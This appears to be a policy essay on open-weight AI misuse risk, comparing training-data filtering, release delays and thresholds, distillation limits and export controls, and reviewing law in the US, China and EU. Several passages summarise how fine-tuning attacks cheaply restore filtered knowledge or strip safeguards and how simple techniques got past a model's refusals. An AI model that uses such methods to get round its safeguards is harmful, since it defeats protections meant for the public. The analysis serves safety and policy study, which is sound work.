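| Restriction | Downloaded weights | Spread of methods | Distillation | Independent training by a funded actor |
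|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | strong for specialised knowledge, doubtful for hacking | none | students can't learn what the teacher lacks | none |
| Delayed release | postpones access | little | none if the model is on sale meanwhile | none |
| Capability thresholds | stop the most dangerous releases, if developers keep to them | little | none if the model is on sale | none |
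| Limits on distillation | next models arrive later | none | slow it | remove a shortcut |
| Secrecy about methods | next models arrive a little later | slows small groups most | little | adds experiments |
| Export controls on chips | next models arrive later | limit who can use a method | little, since it needs few chips | strongest effect |
| Export controls on weights and hosted models | work only before publication | none | can cut off foreign customers | none |

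None of these measures recalls a model that people have already downloaded. The restrictions marked "next models" in the first column make attackers wait longer for a better model than they have now.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the experiment that Casper called a proof of concept. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtering and some without. The target was biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The filter had two stages:

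1. A program searched every document for terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 texts on the unwanted subjects. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to matter and stayed in.
2. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and return the innocent ones to the training data.

For the main part of pretraining, the researchers removed every document the word search flagged, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. For the last 50 billion tokens, they tried filtering both with and without the classifier, and using it let them keep nearly half of the flagged documents. The whole filter takes less than 1% of the computing used for training.

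A model can get 46% on the usual test for this kind of knowledge by always picking the longest of four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that models could guess, and in a second version scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

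The researchers measured the tenfold gain in resistance that Casper reported by attacking their own models, training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly eroded protections added after training, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

Running 10,000 steps costs very little, though. The attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $110 to rent at Spheron's price. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and think the real obstacle is finding the text to train on. The dataset they used and related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. That obstacle should stop a novice but not a state weapons programme, which already has the knowledge.

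Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it answered questions about the passage well. Adding a protection that scrambles how the model processes dangerous text prevented this, but no combination of protections withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. They point out that someone who has the document could read it themselves, so the model adds less. A strong model might still explain a paper that its user couldn't follow.

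These models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Some later results are encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models that work with protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse only at viral proteins, and the decline tended to be greater in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters.

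In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model on filtered text while repeatedly adjusting its weights to make it worse at predicting medical writing. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. However, the model had only 1 billion parameters, and a developer is unlikely to want to remove medicine as a whole.

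The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. A model can produce abuse without any specialised facts, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text didn't consistently make a model harder to corrupt. Hacking is difficult to filter out because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. The cut didn't make the model safe, although the model might have done better without it.

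The UK AI Security Institute rates data filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, alongside audits with full access to the weights. That seems right for biology, but filtering protects nobody if another developer publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered text.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after putting the model on sale, and used the time between to have vetted security partners evaluate it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, who said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. It also lists the protections Z.ai had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring,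 and training to reject malicious tasks.

Only the training to reject malicious tasks is part of the weights. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it couldn't control how people modified the model after publication. Anthropic's researchers soon found that simple techniques often got past the refusals.

The two-week delay was too short to prevent much. If a release leads to 1.6 extra incidents a month, as in the earlier invented example, and the date of the next equivalent model is fixed, a two-week delay prevents about 0.7 incidents and a three-month delay prevents 4.8. Defenders couldn't have repaired much in two weeks either, because open-source maintainers work through reported flaws slowly. Rivals could study the model and collect its outputs from the first day because it was already on sale.

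A short delay is more useful if the developer is prepared to cancel the release when the tests go badly. Z.ai knew before the delay began that the model was better at attacking software than planned, and it published the weights anyway.

### Release thresholds

A threshold commits a developer in advance to withholding a model that proves too dangerous. Concordia AI and Z.ai propose such a system in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026, with three zones:

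| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that others have modified | publishes the weights |
| Yellow | risk is tolerable only with extra measures | releases in stages, admits only vetted users, or offers the model as a service |
| Red | the model crosses a red line, for example in biological weapons | suspends the release |

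The developer assesses a model by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what a well-funded group could train it to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next, for example if DNA suppliers had started screening every order properly. On this view, a delay is most useful when somebody uses it to strengthen a particular defence.

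Under the framework, a developer also shouldn't judge each type of attacker separately, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. A test limited to unskilled users and the unmodified model will miss this risk.

The system has no precise boundary, though. It takes its red lines from a companion document and leaves the extra margin for open weights to "holistic judgment". The company that wants to publish makes that judgement about its own model and isn't required to follow the framework. Concordia AI and Z.ai present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but the stages only delayed the date when everyone could download the weights.

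### Limits on distillation and secrecy about methods

Closed developers try to prevent distillation by banning accounts, hiding their models' reasoning and reserving their best models for selected customers. How much this reduces misuse depends on whether other companies also withhold weights. In the earlier example, a second company could match a new open-weight model after five months with distillation, or after eight without. Blocking distillation prevents no incidents if the first company publishes its weights, because criminals already have the model. If the first company withholds them, blocking distillation delays criminals' access to an equivalent by three months and prevents 4.8 incidents.

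A developer that loses access to Claude can also distill from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nobody can take away. That model is about three months behind the best, so limits on distillation probably delay the developer by a few months at most in the skills it was copying.

The limits can also affect legitimate work. Lambert and Xu (2026) complain in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that Anthropic made its most advanced model less capable when people used it to improve other companies' models.

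Secrecy about training methods slows small groups more than well-funded laboratories, as the months-long gap between o1 and R1 suggested. It is also hard to maintain when others publish. For example, OpenAI could keep all its own methods private without affecting slime and SAO, the two open-source tools behind GLM-5.3's training. *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) credits SAO with speeding up the training runs.

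Secrecy can also hinder safety work. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none said precisely what they had removed, how, or how well it had worked. Outsiders therefore can't easily work out why filtering succeeded in the team's experiment and apparently failed in gpt-oss. A company could publish its safety methods while keeping its methods for improving capability secret.

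### Export controls

Chip controls most restrict groups that want to train their own model, because training takes many chips. The controls can't stop a training method from spreading, but they limit how many people can use it at full scale.

Export controls on chips have held back Chinese developers less than intended. Z.ai claims it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's chips, according to the news aggregator Particle.news (*Z.ai Releases GLM-5.2 Open-Weight Model Trained on Huawei Chips*). Chinese companies have also smuggled in American chips or rented them abroad.

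Chip controls may even encourage companies to publish weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve customers while they train their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the models for customers. The controls could therefore delay Chinese models but make their weights more likely to be published.

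Controls on the models themselves depend on someone still being able to cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. It could do this only because the weights were on its own servers. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

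After a model's weights are published, the main remaining points of control are the sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, and the companies that host models. They can check customers and remove dangerous versions. But people who modify a model and upload it again often leave out the original restrictions on its use.

### Whether restraint is futile

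If one company decides that its model is too dangerous to publish, another can freely publish such a model with minimal evaluation, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary*. The same is true of countries, since American law can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing. If others will publish anyway, a company that holds back loses users and influence and hardly makes anyone safer.

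How little it achieves depends on how many others there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of k companies would take six months on average to publish a model of a given strength, at random times and independently of the rest. The average wait for the first such model is then 6/k months:

| Companies willing to publish | Average wait for the first model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months |
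| 3 | 2 months |
| 2 | 3 months |
| 1 | 6 months |

Attackers wait nine days longer if one of five companies holds back, and three months longer if one of the last two does. The argument that holding back is futile is therefore nearly right for the first company to do so, but increasingly wrong for those that follow.

Few companies release the weights of near-frontier models, because these models cost so much to develop. Most of the strongest publishers are Chinese, and Webster is certain that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights if it wanted to. A single government decision could therefore stop several companies from releasing weights at once.

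The companies aren't really independent, because they learn from one another's releases and react to one another's decisions. One company's restraint could therefore lengthen the wait by more or less than the table shows.

A delay can be valuable because it gives defenders time, but Project Glasswing showed that repairs can lag far behind discoveries.

Some of the people who would have to agree already share an assessment of the problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up a research agenda in Singapore with contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agenda, which isn't binding on any government or company, describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as "a shared international interest".

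### The case against restriction

Lambert and the newsletter writer Xu fear that governments will ban open models, on purpose or by accident. They argue that free software has let students learn, inventors start companies and newcomers challenge monopolies. Their main example is Linux, which runs more than 90% of the world's cloud computing and gave people an alternative to Windows. They see AI as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, with open-weight models as the only alternative for start-ups, universities and businesses.

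The worry about concentrated power has become more concrete. In June, a single letter from a government department led a company to turn off its best models for everybody. Hospitals and newspapers that ran open-weight models on their own computers kept their access. If only a few companies held capable models, they and the governments over them could decide who may use AI and for what, and those decisions might be worse than some of the misuse they prevented. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that open weights allow people in poorer countries to adapt models to languages and needs that commercial developers neglect.

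Restrictions would also hold back research that needs the weights. Without new releases, outside scientists would have to use ageing models or ask the companies for permission.

Finally, Lambert and Xu expect the rest of the world to adopt China's open models if the United States restricts its own. American start-ups in programming and law already build on Chinese open-weight models because they can't afford the closed American ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reaches a similar conclusion and wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. An American ban alone would do little against misuse at present, since attackers could still download the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese. It would also remove Amazon's Ergo and its successors, and with them any influence American developers have over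 how open-weight models handle safety.

Lambert and Xu are less convincing when they argue that openness makes AI more secure. With ordinary software, many people can read the code, find a flaw and publish a repair. But nobody can find a dangerous skill by reading a model's 2.8 trillion weights, and a developer who learns of one can't repair the copies people have downloaded. Lambert and Xu accept that models near the frontier need watching, and they wrote in June, two months before GLM-5.3. Their economic figures are for software in general, and Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute.

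Most of these objections apply much less to milder measures than to a ban. A developer that filters the biology of dangerous viruses out of its training data can still publish its weights. Start-ups and most researchers would hardly notice the omission, but virologists would, and O'Brien and colleagues' filter also removed many harmless documents. A delay of a few months would inconvenience users more than filtering, but far less than never having the model.

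### Law and policy in December 2026

The United States doesn't require companies to get permission before publishing weights. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of advanced models, which gives the government access up to 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review concentrates on the best closed American models and exempts open-weight ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House had no plans to publish the details. China's state news agency cited people familiar with the plan who said that open-weight models might face review later if they made a leap in capability (新华网, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

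The exemption made some sense in August, when American open-weight models were well behind closed ones. But it leaves out open-weight models, for which a check before release matters most because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

The White House hasn't given open weights much formal support either. Stan (2026) noted in August, in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, that open-weight models were missing from its list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Companies that use the models are lobbying to keep access to them. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made this request to lawmakers on 2 December, arguing that the models lower costs across many industries.

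In July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but in the same speech asked for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance the two. He infers that officials didn't consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and suggests that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds. He wrote this on 17 August, before people could download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, both much better at attacking software. For now, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and state which uses they prohibit.

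The European Union places the most explicit duties on developers, though it doesn't forbid them to publish weights. Under its AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release and clear documentation because models are hard to monitor after publication. Anyone who significantly changes a published model's capabilities or risks takes on a provider's duties for the new version. Regulators can enforce those duties against a company that sells the modified model, but an anonymous uploader would be much harder to find.
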